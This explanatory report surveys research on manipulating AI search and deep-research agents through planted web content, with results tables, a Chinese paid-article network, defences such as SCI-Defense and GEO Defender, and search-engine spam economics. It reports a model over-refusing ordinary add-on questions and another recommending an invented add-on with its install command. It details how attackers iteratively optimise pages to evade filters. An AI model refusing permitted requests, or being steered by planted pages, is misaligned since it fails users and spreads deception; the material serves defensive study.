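Zhang and colleagues then tested what would happen if someone added a recommendation to such a page. They published nothing. Their software sat between the agent and the search service, and when the chosen page appeared in the results, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's search snippet, which was typically about 25 words long. If the search didn't return the page, nothing changed. No report named the invented product in those cases, so:

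share of reports naming it = share of runs returning the page × share naming it when returned

The table shows the results when the attacker altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the product, when the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

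The paper's abstract describes the range in the last row, 38% to 51%, as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the results, the same range is the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs where the search returned the page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product.

The agents' results differ because they select text differently. Co-STORM put every returned snippet into its notes, so it always cited the altered page. OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to each part of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text. Results also varied by topic. When the page was returned, STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service every time but never named an invented cryptocurrency investment. The attacker had almost no opportunity to influence answers about weight-loss supplements, because hardly any user-written page came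 up more than once.

Longer pages weakened the attack but didn't stop it. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, yet the agents named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread.

These results come from a simulation that made the attack easier in some ways. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' own search records, whereas an outsider would have to guess them by running similar searches. The planted words also appeared in the snippet immediately and stayed there. On a live forum, a moderator might delete the comment, or the search engine might not index it for weeks. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was old by 2026.

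Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products. Those companies run the searches on their own servers, so testing the products would have required publishing false recommendations on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical. They could only count how often each product cited user-written pages. Google's product did so in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI's in 3 of 748. An agent can read a page without citing it, so these figures don't show how often either product would repeat a planted claim. OpenAI's low figure could mean that its product avoids such pages or that it reads them but rarely cites them.

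After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying this on their pages, and the moderators changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. In 10% of cases, the report named a compound that doesn't exist.

Blocking eight user-written sites prevents attacks through those sites. It also removed about two of the 12.5 pages that Co-STORM retrieved per question, and the agent didn't search for replacements. The reports' average score from an automated judge fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues think the real loss is greater, because their measures barely account for the first-hand experience that people look for on forums. That is plausible, but they measured only a small loss, in one agent.

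Perplexity filters failed for the same reason as in the tests on Gemini. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would have removed honest posts first. Comparing finished reports didn't help either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another.

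### From a mention to a recommendation

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and inserted the attacker's material directly into the search results. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product, because an answer can also name a product to warn against it. The table shows the average success rate across the models.

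| Planted material | Recommended the product |
|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the model instructions | 0.3% |
| Hidden text that poses as evidence | 2.4% |
| A search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page that poses as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that build on one another's claims | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions, the classic form of prompt injection, almost never worked, but the models were much easier to mislead with apparent evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. Neither extra copies of a single source nor the pages' position in the results made much difference. An attacker who owned enough of the retrieved pages could also sway a vote among them.

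Across all attack types, the planted material succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 0.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude was also too cautious when there was no attack. When Chen and colleagues asked it for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to the same questions, but when three planted pages praised an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on all 10 times and supplied the command to install it.

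The 0.0% also comes from a static evaluation, in which Chen and colleagues wrote the planted pages in advance and didn't revise them after seeing a model's answers. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker that edited one retrieved page, checked where the model then ranked a chosen business, and could try again up to 20 times. It got the business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials on two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. When the researchers reran the winning edits in new sessions, they worked about 80% of the time.

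Only 12.5% of Chen and colleagues' attacks had worked on Haiku 4.5. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Caville's attacker promoted a real business that the page already mentioned, which is easier to believe than an unknown brand. The 124 trials also covered only eight combinations of question and model. In both papers, claims generally worked better than commands.

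Caville and colleagues kept the other sources and the order of all the sources the same throughout. If each attempt had run a new search, a change in rank might have come from different search results instead of the edit. Anthropic's interface let them save the retrieved pages and later return them to the model as search results. The corresponding tools from OpenAI and Google didn't allow both steps, so the experiment covers only Claude. It also doesn't test whether a new search would still return the edited page.

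### Fifteen methods under one test

Developers of GEO methods have usually tested them with their own products, prompts and scoring. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on the same task. A language model receives a request such as "I am looking for a blender" and a list of 7 to 10 items with descriptions, and puts the items in order. The attacker may change one description. Every item takes a turn as the target, which gives 729 targets in 83 lists. Because language models favour some positions in a list, the researchers shuffled each list ten times and used the target's median rank. They then calculated:

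gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

If the seller's boots move from eighth to third in a list of ten, the gain is 5/9, or 0.56.

Three of the methods use the ranker's weights to optimise a string of tokens and add it to the end of the description. Ten have a language model rewrite the description in a fixed way, such as by adding quotations or making it sound more authoritative, without using the ranker. The other two have a language model write a persuasive addition. One of these, tree search, submits its additions to the ranker and develops the best five further at each stage, using about 74 ranker responses per target.

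The table shows some of the results on the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B. The filter is another language model, which judges whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

| Method | Average gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by the filter | Gain left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama attacker | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 |
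| Tree search, Qwen attacker | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 |
| Rewriting in all styles at once | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 |
| Adding quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.020 |
| Authoritative rewriting | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 |
| One persuasive addition, no feedback | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 |
| StealthRank (uses the weights) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| RAF (uses the weights) | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | −0.002 |

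The attackers with the most access did worst, but a model's weights may still be useful to an attacker. The methods that used the weights optimised their text for one ranking prompt, and Nimase and colleagues tested it under another, as would happen if a company kept its prompt secret. Only tree search used rankings produced with the real prompt. An attacker with both the weights and the real prompt might do much better, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Tree search's lead over the best simple rewriting method was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons.

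The scoring procedure mattered more than most of the methods. Nimase and colleagues rescored, under the shared test, texts that StealthRank's own software had produced and scored. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, although the texts were unchanged. The original software used a chat format meant for an older model, laid out the products and worded the request differently, and didn't take a median over ten orders. The researchers didn't test these differences one at a time, so they can't say which caused the fall. Differences in gains between papers may therefore reflect the scoring scripts more than the attacks.

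### What a 6% false-positive rate buys

Nimase and colleagues set the filter to flag 6% of the original descriptions, to match the rate of a simpler filter that looks for promotional words and phrases such as "top choice". In a shop with 10,000 honest listings, either filter would wrongly flag about 600.

The filter gave a tree-search text a higher score than a random original 95% of the time with the Llama attacker and 88% with the Qwen attacker. These are high results on a common measure of detection, but a working filter has to use a single threshold. At a threshold with a 6% false-positive rate, it caught 60% of the Llama attacker's texts and only 22% of the Qwen attacker's. The filter ran on a Qwen model of the same size as the Qwen attacker, so it may have given lower scores to text in its own style, though the benchmark didn't test this.

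The share of texts caught can also overstate how well a filter works. The filter flagged 31% of the descriptions rewritten in all styles at once, but the average gain fell by only 14%, from 0.125 to 0.108, because most of the flagged rewrites hadn't moved their product up. More than 90% of the rewrites that reached first place got past the filter.

The word filter caught different attacks, flagging 74% of those all-style rewrites but only 19% of the ones that added statistics. Using both filters limited every rewriting method's gain to at most 0.046, but raised the false-positive rate to 10%. Tree search with the Qwen attacker still had a gain of 0.081. A threshold also doesn't carry over well between catalogues. One set to flag 5% of originals in four of the datasets flagged 43% in the fifth.

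Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker in the benchmark optimised its text against the filter. Tree search already revises its text according to the ranker's response, and an attacker could add the filter's output to that feedback. Detection rates would therefore probably be lower on a platform whose sellers knew about the filter.

### A network of paid articles

Some sellers already pay to influence AI answers. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a paid service that, within days, got major AI assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the broadcast in *GEOHUNTER* and try to map one of the operations behind such services.

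The researchers paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, which gave them two accounts they knew belonged to the network. Because a paid article has to name its client, they searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the client names found on those accounts, which led them to new accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it wrote about several clients, shared near-identical titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

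This turned up 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and classed 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid promotion. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as face masks and exam courses. The typical account on Bilibili, the platform with the most complete data, had 9 followers, so the articles evidently weren't written for subscribers. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of these articles that ranked or recommended products in a category rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

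Except for the two purchased articles, the researchers inferred which articles were paid for. A person checked a sample of accounts and confirmed 60 of the 65 that the rule had accepted. But the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them, so the check is weak evidence that the method excludes innocent accounts.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants shopping questions and traced the pages they cited. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that could still be retrieved. The figure rises to 20% if it counts every page that named the relevant client, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

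A 52% naming rate doesn't show that the articles worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named those companies without them. Clients that published more weren't named more often. In an earlier round of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page also named it and 15% of the time otherwise, but a well-known brand is more likely to appear in both cited pages and answers. The researchers also queried older ChatGPT and Gemini models through programming interfaces, so the results may not match what users of the current apps see.

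One case gives clearer evidence that a claim can spread into AI answers. Articles from the network described a hierarchy of road-bike makers, "one king and four queens", with a client as king. Baidu's assistant repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited pages that contained it, and Gemini repeated it from a network article. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and said that the client's title came from commercial promotion. The assistants were also harder to influence where an official record existed. Of 25 answers about a stock-advice company in the network, 19 mentioned its regulatory penalty, despite articles defending the company.

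The network behaved like an adaptive attacker. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its main example, and the share of Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle campaign made this switch within days in September 2026, and some of its new articles warned readers about misleading rankings before giving the client's "real" position. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients had asked for something else. Either way, a classifier trained on the old titles would have missed many of the new articles.

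Its publishing pattern changed less. Accounts kept posting about the same clients in the same weeks, and almost half of the titles that moved from Bilibili to another platform, Baijiahao, did so within an hour. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from a coordinated group as a single source. Three pages that only seem independent would then count as one, which would address the weakness Chen and colleagues found.

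### Two defences and the attackers they faced

SCI-Defense looks for text that uses persuasion to rank higher. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a conclusion. Two smaller checks look for strange strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason so a seller can appeal.

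A single strong device is usually enough for a flag. If the highest of the five scores, *m*, is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is at least:

0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65)

The threshold is 0.55. A top score of 0.7 gives 0.53, so the text passes unless the other devices also score highly, while a top score of 0.8 gives 0.59 and the text fails. Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks that a language model had optimised to rank first. It caught 89.6% of those written as reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of unaltered texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three.

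Those attacks were adapted to the ranker but not to the defence. In the threat model, the attacker doesn't know about SCI-Defense, so the figures come from a static evaluation. A seller who did know could keep revising a listing until no device scored above 0.7. It is unknown whether such a listing would still win. This is the most useful question to test, because if a listing could pass the filter only by giving up the arguments that persuade the ranker, the defence would have succeeded. The defence also did much better on Amazon listings than on passages from web pages, where it caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the reviews.

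Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, describe GEO Defender, which works at two points. It first retrains a small part of a ranker to put an original page above a version rewritten by a GEO tool. For each page, the training compares the new ranker's probability with the old one's:

shift = log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the old ranker gave the rewritten page 0.40 and the original 0.20, and the new one gives them 0.10 and 0.40. The natural logs of the scores shift by −1.39 for the rewritten page and +0.69 for the original. The training loss falls as the original's shift rises further above the rewritten page's. At a strength setting of 1, it falls here from 0.69 to 0.12. The training also puts other relevant pages above the rewritten one, so that the ranker doesn't just learn to recognise matching pairs. In the second stage, the model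 that writes the answer gets guidelines on which sources to trust, which another model has compiled from earlier successes and failures.

Across seven GEO methods and five language models, GEO Defender reduced the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% while preserving 94.12% of the use of honest evidence. Li and colleagues report that it also worked on methods it hadn't been trained on, which is a harder test than repeating the training attacks. But those methods were designed to influence the model that writes the answer, not to get past GEO Defender, so a search company can't use the 6.20% to predict what would happen after sellers started testing their pages against the new ranker.

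### Whether the old tricks still work

Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, led by a different Chen, which reports that AI search engines remove traditional spam during retrieval, but that text aimed at the answer-writing model still works. This is plausible because search companies have spent decades training classifiers on stuffed keywords and link farms, whereas a fluent page with statistics and quotations looks like the pages they want to keep.

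But text can influence a model only if the model receives it. Caville and colleagues cite recent work in which attacks that succeeded when researchers gave the text directly to the model failed once it had to get through retrieval and ranking. The two findings are compatible if some persuasive pages survive retrieval and many don't. So success rates from experiments that skip retrieval, including those of Chen and colleagues and Caville and colleagues, are not estimates of how often an attack would work on the live web.

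The Chinese network also suggests that the older methods haven't disappeared. Half of its 2026 recommendation titles on Bilibili repeated the search keyword, and half included the year. Its operators spread near-identical articles over many accounts, much as a link farm spreads links. They avoided the hardest part of traditional spam, building a site that search engines trust, by publishing on platforms the engines already trusted. In the first round of questions, 27% of the Baidu assistant's citations came from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. Baidu's assistant also had the largest share of the cited pages that strict attribution traced to the network. Writing text that a model will repeat is new, but getting that text retrieved still depends a good deal on traditional search optimisation.

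### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Li and colleagues repeat another researcher's view that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". Their own defence shows why the two are hard to tell apart. The rewritten pages it demotes keep the facts of the originals, and the features it learns to penalise, such as statistics and citations, are also common on good pages. If the boot seller hires an editor to add accurate measurements to a vague description, the ranker may demote the improved page as if it were an attack.

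The filter in GEO-BENCH has a similar problem because it relies on a model to judge the writer's intent, and most product descriptions are meant both to inform buyers and to rank well. Nimase and colleagues call the ten rewriting styles "white-hat", a term for legitimate optimisation. An invented statistic in a polite rewrite is worse for the buyer than a clumsy phrase like "top choice", but they measure rank and detectability, not whether the added statistics and quotations are true.

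A seller's actions are easier to judge than the seller's intentions. Adding the boots' true weight to the shop's own page helps the reader whether or not a model reads it. Inventing a laboratory test is deceptive even if the boots are excellent. So is posing as a satisfied customer on a forum, even if every word about the boots is correct, because readers and models both give extra weight to people with nothing to sell. Chinese law similarly requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, so, as Tang and colleagues explain, an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even when it is accurate.

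This standard leaves some cases unsettled. A seller might publish 50 accurate, labelled articles that differ only in their titles. None of them deceives anyone, but together they could crowd independent reviews out of an answer's sources. Competition also pushes honest sellers toward whatever improves their place in the model's answers. Caville and colleagues cite a benchmark, C-SEO Bench, in which the gains from rewriting could fade when several sellers did it at once. In that case the boot seller might have to optimise just to keep the same place, and the searcher would get more polished pages but not necessarily a better answer.

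## Defending a search engine in operation

A search company can't stop serving results while it looks for a better defence, so much of its protection comes from making attacks slower and more expensive. One way is to keep its methods secret. In January 2026, Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, told a US court in a sworn statement that "fighting spam depends on obscurity". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

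Cryptographers usually take the opposite view. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A key is short, and its owner can replace it quickly if it leaks. The closest equivalent in a spam detector is its trained weights, which take much longer to replace, and attackers can learn a good deal about them from labels or ranks alone.

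### Google's spam scores in court

Reid made her statement in an antitrust case. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised the search market, and his final judgment of December 2025 requires the company to share data with qualifying competitors. For each page in its index, Google must disclose an identifier, the web address, when it first saw the page and last crawled it, a device-type flag, and a spam score. It must also share the user data behind two of its models, including queries, locations and clicks.

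Reid objected that the spam scores could leak. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites and replace the content, and they could plausibly use the scores to find sites that Google considers low-risk. They could also train a surrogate detector on the scores, which are in effect Google's labels for every page in its index. But Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the disclosure as a one-time snapshot, which would become less useful each time Google retrained its detector.

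Arguing for her employer's request to delay the order, Reid also claimed that outside knowledge of a spam signal "eliminates the value" of it. That goes too far. Site owners have known for more than two decades that Google counts links, but spammers still have to get them. Secrecy matters more for signals that are easy to fake, such as the number of words in a title.

The order limits who can receive the data. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a competitor must meet data-security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no national-security risk and show that it plans to compete in search. Google wanted competitors to requalify every year. The government called this unnecessary red tape, but Judge Mehta agreed with Google because an audit may come only after "the mischief has likely already occurred".

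On 7 May 2026, Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal. He found that any sharing was still months away, so Google faced no immediate harm, and that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for judging the harms. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and Google can then ask for a pause again. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether shared spam scores would lead to more spam. Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027.

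### Altered results for rank trackers

A company can also make its system harder to study by giving suspected bots false results. Rank trackers are programs that repeat searches automatically and record where each site appears. Honest shops and spammers can both use them to see whether an edit improved their ranking. Google forbids automated searches without permission, including searches to check rankings.

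Since September 2026, several rank-tracking companies have reported that Google sometimes returns normal-looking pages with the wrong results. The most detailed measurements come from one of these companies, Nozzle, which recorded the sites that usually appeared in the top ten for each search between 20 August and 9 September. It counted a later page as altered if fewer than half of those sites appeared and they returned on a later attempt. *Poisoned SERPs* (Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that 8% of the 17.8 million pages that Nozzle could judge up to 9 October were altered, compared with 0.17% in the earlier period.

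The share of altered pages peaked at about a quarter between 27 and 29 September. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* reports that 80% of the altered results lasted for only one reading. Real changes in ranking usually last longer. Some of the unusual results might still have been real changes, because a site owner quoted by a search consultant confirmed a sharp fall during a Google spam update on the 29th.

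Other vendors describe similar problems. In Search Engine Journal's *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results*, Ahrefs estimates that 5% to 20% of results were affected, depending on the data supplier, and SEOmonitor says that about 8% of each day's results are incomplete or incorrect. These companies can measure the results they receive but can't observe how Google chose them. They also have a commercial interest in blaming Google, rather than their own collection methods, for bad data.

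Google has not confirmed their account. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, published on 2 December, says that Google has described its measures only as a way to curb abuse. *What's Changing in Google Search Results with Google.com/goto Links?* (Kazlauskas, 2026) quotes a Google statement that mentions "technical measures against evolving forms of abuse", but Google made that statement in August, before Nozzle found any altered pages, and was discussing new redirect links that hide the addresses of results.

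Nozzle believes that Google's main target is AI companies that collect search results in bulk. Google's AI-written summaries appeared on 34.9% of the altered pages, compared with 54.2% of normal pages. Some of the altered pages could therefore be a version that is cheaper to produce, which Google sends to suspected bots, rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead anyone.

Whatever the reason, false results would interfere with an attacker who uses rankings to train a surrogate or test an edit. The boot seller could respond by running each search three times and trusting a result only if at least two attempts agree. If 8% of pages were altered at random, the chance of getting at least two altered pages would be:

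3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

Comparing three copies of each results page takes three times as many searches, and repeated searches through the same route may all be affected. On one of Nozzle's collection routes, between 9% and 30% of pages were altered, compared with between 1% and 7% on another route on the same days. At a rate of 30%, the chance that at least two of the three copies are altered is 22%, if each is altered independently.

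The tracking company AccuRanker instead compares each new results page with those from previous days. If fewer than half of the usual sites appear, it searches again and accepts the change if the same new sites appear again. The boot seller can also check a few searches by hand, or look up the shop's position in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners. Secrecy and false results can therefore delay an attacker, but they don't make the engine immune. The delay is useful mainly if the search company improves its other defences in the meantime.

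### From crawl limits to penalties

The first of those defences is to limit what enters the index. Reid said that Google uses page-quality and freshness signals to choose what to crawl, and that only a fraction of the pages it crawls reach the index. Suppose a crawler fetches at most 50 pages a day from a site with no history. A spammer with 100,000 pages would need 2,000 days to have them all crawled on one site, or ten days if they were spread over 200 sites. At $10 per domain name, the extra sites would cost about two cents per page, but 200 new sites with similar content are easier to notice than one. The limit also delays the crawling of a legitimate new site with a large catalogue.

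Google says it detects spam violations through automated systems and, when needed, human review, but it publishes much more about what it forbids than about how it detects it. It calls its main automated system SpamBrain. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Fighting SERP Tracking. AI Agents May Make It Worse* points to Google research papers on a spam detector called SAFE and a system for shutting down clusters called S-CTS. It says the papers allude to attackers who change their content in response to Google's actions.

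A search engine can make evasion harder by relying on signals that are harder for a spammer to get than for an honest site. A shop that has sold good boots for ten years may have earned links from hiking clubs and magazines, while a spammer has to buy similar links or build something worth linking to. TrustRank, which starts from sites that people have checked, relies on this difference.

Spammers can avoid building a reputation by using one that someone else earned. Three of Google's spam policies deal with this. One covers people who buy an expired domain, such as that of a former school, and use it for casino pages. Another covers hackers who add pages to somebody else's site. The third, the site reputation policy, covers site owners who publish outside material mainly so that it benefits from the site's existing ranking signals. Google's example is an educational site that hosts sponsored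 reviews of payday loans.

This kind of borrowing works partly because Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. That assumption helps an honest publisher whose new article has no links yet, but it also gives a spammer a reason to rent space on that publisher's site.

Human reviewers can consider evidence that is hard to reduce to a score. When Google reviews a site under the reputation policy, it considers whether the page looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is lower, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor decides the case. Google says it rarely performs these reviews, although it also uses reports from the public to improve its automated systems.

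Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Under the reputation policy, the consequences depend on where the searcher is. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may take manual action against the pages. Inside it, Google may instead treat the pages as separate from the main site, so that they rank on their own merits. The European approach removes the advantage the pages gained from the main site without adding a penalty. It does less harm if the reviewer is wrong, but a spammer who gets caught loses only the time and money spent on the attempt.

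Penalties deter a shop with a reputation to protect more than a spammer with disposable domains. They can also hurt the owner of a hacked site, because hackers often use cloaking to keep the owner from noticing the pages they add. Google notifies affected owners through Search Console and lets them ask for reconsideration.

### AI answers under the spam policies

Google used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". In May 2026, it expanded the definition to include attempts to manipulate AI-written responses in its search engine. *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, by Schwartz, compares the two versions. AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above ordinary results, and AI Mode answers searches in a conversation.

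Under the new wording, a page that never ranks highly can still count as spam if someone used it to manipulate a written answer. But the wording doesn't define where ordinary optimisation ends. On 15 May, Google (2026) also announced a guide to help site owners appear in its AI features, which advises them to publish valuable and unique content. The boot seller could follow that advice and still not know whether asking ten hiking sites to mention the shop would break the rules.

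Google began rolling out a spam update in June 2026, its second that year. Search Engine Journal reports that the update enforced existing policies, including the one on AI responses. Google hasn't said whether it will enforce that policy through dedicated updates or rely on SpamBrain and manual reviews. Site owners have no dashboard that shows whether an AI answer cited or ignored them. This gives manipulators less feedback, but an honest site may not discover that it has disappeared from the answers.

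### One threshold, 100 million pages

Suppose a search engine finds 100 million new pages, of which 5% are spam. Its detector catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest pages. The share of flags that are wrong is:

honest pages flagged / all pages flagged = 950,000 / (950,000 + 4,750,000) = 1/6

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest pages, but one in six flagged pages is honest because there are 19 honest pages for every spam page. If the engine removed every flagged page, it would lose 950,000 honest pages and still contain 250,000 spam pages.

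If spammers adapt and the detection rate falls to 50%, the number of missed spam pages rises tenfold, from 250,000 to 2.5 million. The detector still flags 950,000 honest pages, which now make up more than a quarter of all flagged pages.

The company could raise the threshold for flagging a page. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of the original spam and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest pages.

| Setting | Spam pages caught | Spam pages missed | Honest pages flagged |
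|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,750,000 | 250,000 | 950,000 |
| Stricter | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 95,000 |
| Pages between the two thresholds | 750,000 | – | 855,000 |

More than half of the pages between the thresholds are honest, so the company might automatically remove only the pages above the stricter threshold, and demote the ones in between or give them a second check. Reviewing those 1.6 million pages by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 53,500 hours, or a full year for 27 people. A second automated check would be cheaper, but it would help only if it used different evidence, because two checks that rely on the same wording tend to make the same mistakes.

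The example also shows that delaying spammers helps even if they eventually get past every detector, because they have less time to profit before the next one is released. Suppose the company releases a new detector every 90 days, and each one catches 95% of spam until spammers find a way around it and 50% afterward. If they need 30 days, average detection over the period is 65%. If secrecy increases this to 60 days, the average rises to 80%, and the number of missed pages falls from 1.75 million to 1 million.

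### How long a spam page must survive

A spammer who wants to make money needs a page to survive long enough to pay for itself. Suppose each page costs $2, one in ten ranks, and a page that ranks earns $0.50 a day. The spammer has to make ten pages, at a total cost of $20, to get one that ranks:

days to break even = $2 / (0.1 × $0.50) = 40

If the engine has a constant chance *h* of removing a ranked page each day, the page survives for 1/*h* days on average. At 2% a day, it lasts 50 days and earns $25, a profit of $5. At 3%, it lasts about 33 days and earns $16.67, a loss of $3.33. So a detector that misses 97% of the surviving spam each day can still make this business unprofitable.

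If machine-written text cuts the cost of a page from $2 to $0.10, the spammer breaks even in two days, and the search engine would have to remove ranked spam at a rate of more than 50% a day to make it unprofitable. The company can't make text expensive again, but it can require other things that cost money, such as links or established domains. If each page also needed $3 worth of these, it would cost $3.10 in total and would have to stay ranked for 62 days to break even.

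Penalties against whole sites can have a larger effect. Suppose each ranked page has only a 0.1% chance of detection each day, and the detections are independent. On its own, a page would survive for 1,000 days on average. But if a spammer puts 100 ranked pages on one site and a single detection removes them all, the site's daily risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The site would last about 11 days on average, down from the original 40. The spammer could spread the pages over more sites, but would have to pay for each one and make it rank.

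Removing a whole site because of one flagged page would be dangerous for honest sites. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would almost certainly flag at least one thread on a forum with 1,000 honest threads. An attacker could also get a rival forum removed by posting one spam comment. The company would need stronger evidence, such as many flagged pages or a human review, before it removed a whole site.

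### Testing the whole system

The examples above use fixed rates, but a company has to measure what its own system can withstand. It can test this on a private copy of the index to avoid publishing false pages on the web.

1. Write the threat model before choosing the attacks. For the boot seller, the goal could be a place in the top ten for 50 queries. The seller could edit the shop's pages, buy 20 links, check ranks once a day and spend $5,000 over 90 days. A second threat model could describe a spammer with 200 disposable domains.

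2. Attack the whole pipeline, and let the attackers revise their pages after they see the results. A page should have to pass the crawler, the spam classifier, retrieval and ranking before it counts as a success. If the engine writes answers, the test should also record whether the answer cites the page and recommends the product. The testers should distrust a result in which a larger budget doesn't help the attackers, which can mean that the attack is faulty.

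3. Fix the false-positive rate before comparing defences. With a limit of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 honest pages should produce only one wrong flag on average, too few to measure the rate reliably. A sample of 100,000 should produce about 100. It should include small shops, forums and less common languages, because a low average can hide a high error rate for one group.

4. Report the rank gain left after filtering, as GEO-BENCH does, as well as the share of attacks caught. A filter can catch most of the altered pages but miss the few that gain the most places.

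5. Hold back some attacks that the defence's developers have never seen. A separate team should create them, preferably with methods that differ from those in the training data. Once the developers have studied a held-back attack and adjusted the system to stop it, it no longer tests how the system handles something new, so the team has to replace it.

6. Repeat the test after each release, using both the old successful attacks and new ones optimised against the updated system. A change anywhere in the pipeline can reopen a weakness. If a new ranker gives searchers better results on ordinary queries but raises the attackers' remaining gain from three places to seven, the company should know that before it puts the ranker into use.
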